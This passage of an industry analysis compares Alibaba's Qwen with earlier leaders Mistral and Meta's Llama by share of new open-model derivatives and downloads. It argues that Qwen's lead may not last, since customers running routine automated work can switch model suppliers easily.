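Llama's history supports Lambert on downloads, since the family kept a large number of them even after it was abandoned. It also suggests that Qwen's lead is less secure among new projects, which have no existing model to replace. Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but Meta had taken the lead by the summer of 2024. Qwen's share was 69% in February 2026, after Lambert and Brand excluded GGUF copies and models with almost no downloads. That is higher than Mistral's or Meta's peak, but both companies' shares fell within months of peaking.

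Llama also declined under conditions that don't yet apply to Qwen. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta released no successor for over a year, and Qwen already had good models in the sizes people wanted. Alibaba, by contrast, released a new small model on 4 December. A competitor could probably displace Qwen quickly only if Alibaba stopped releasing new small models and the competitor had a full range of its own.

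Demand may also move towards the kind of model Alibaba offers. Lambert predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automated tasks, which will bring more investment in efficient, specialised models. Small Qwen models suit such work, but so do DeepSeek's cheap Flash models and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. A company that uses a hosted model for these tasks can change supplier in an afternoon, so Qwen's lead in downloads gives Alibaba little protection from competitors for this work.
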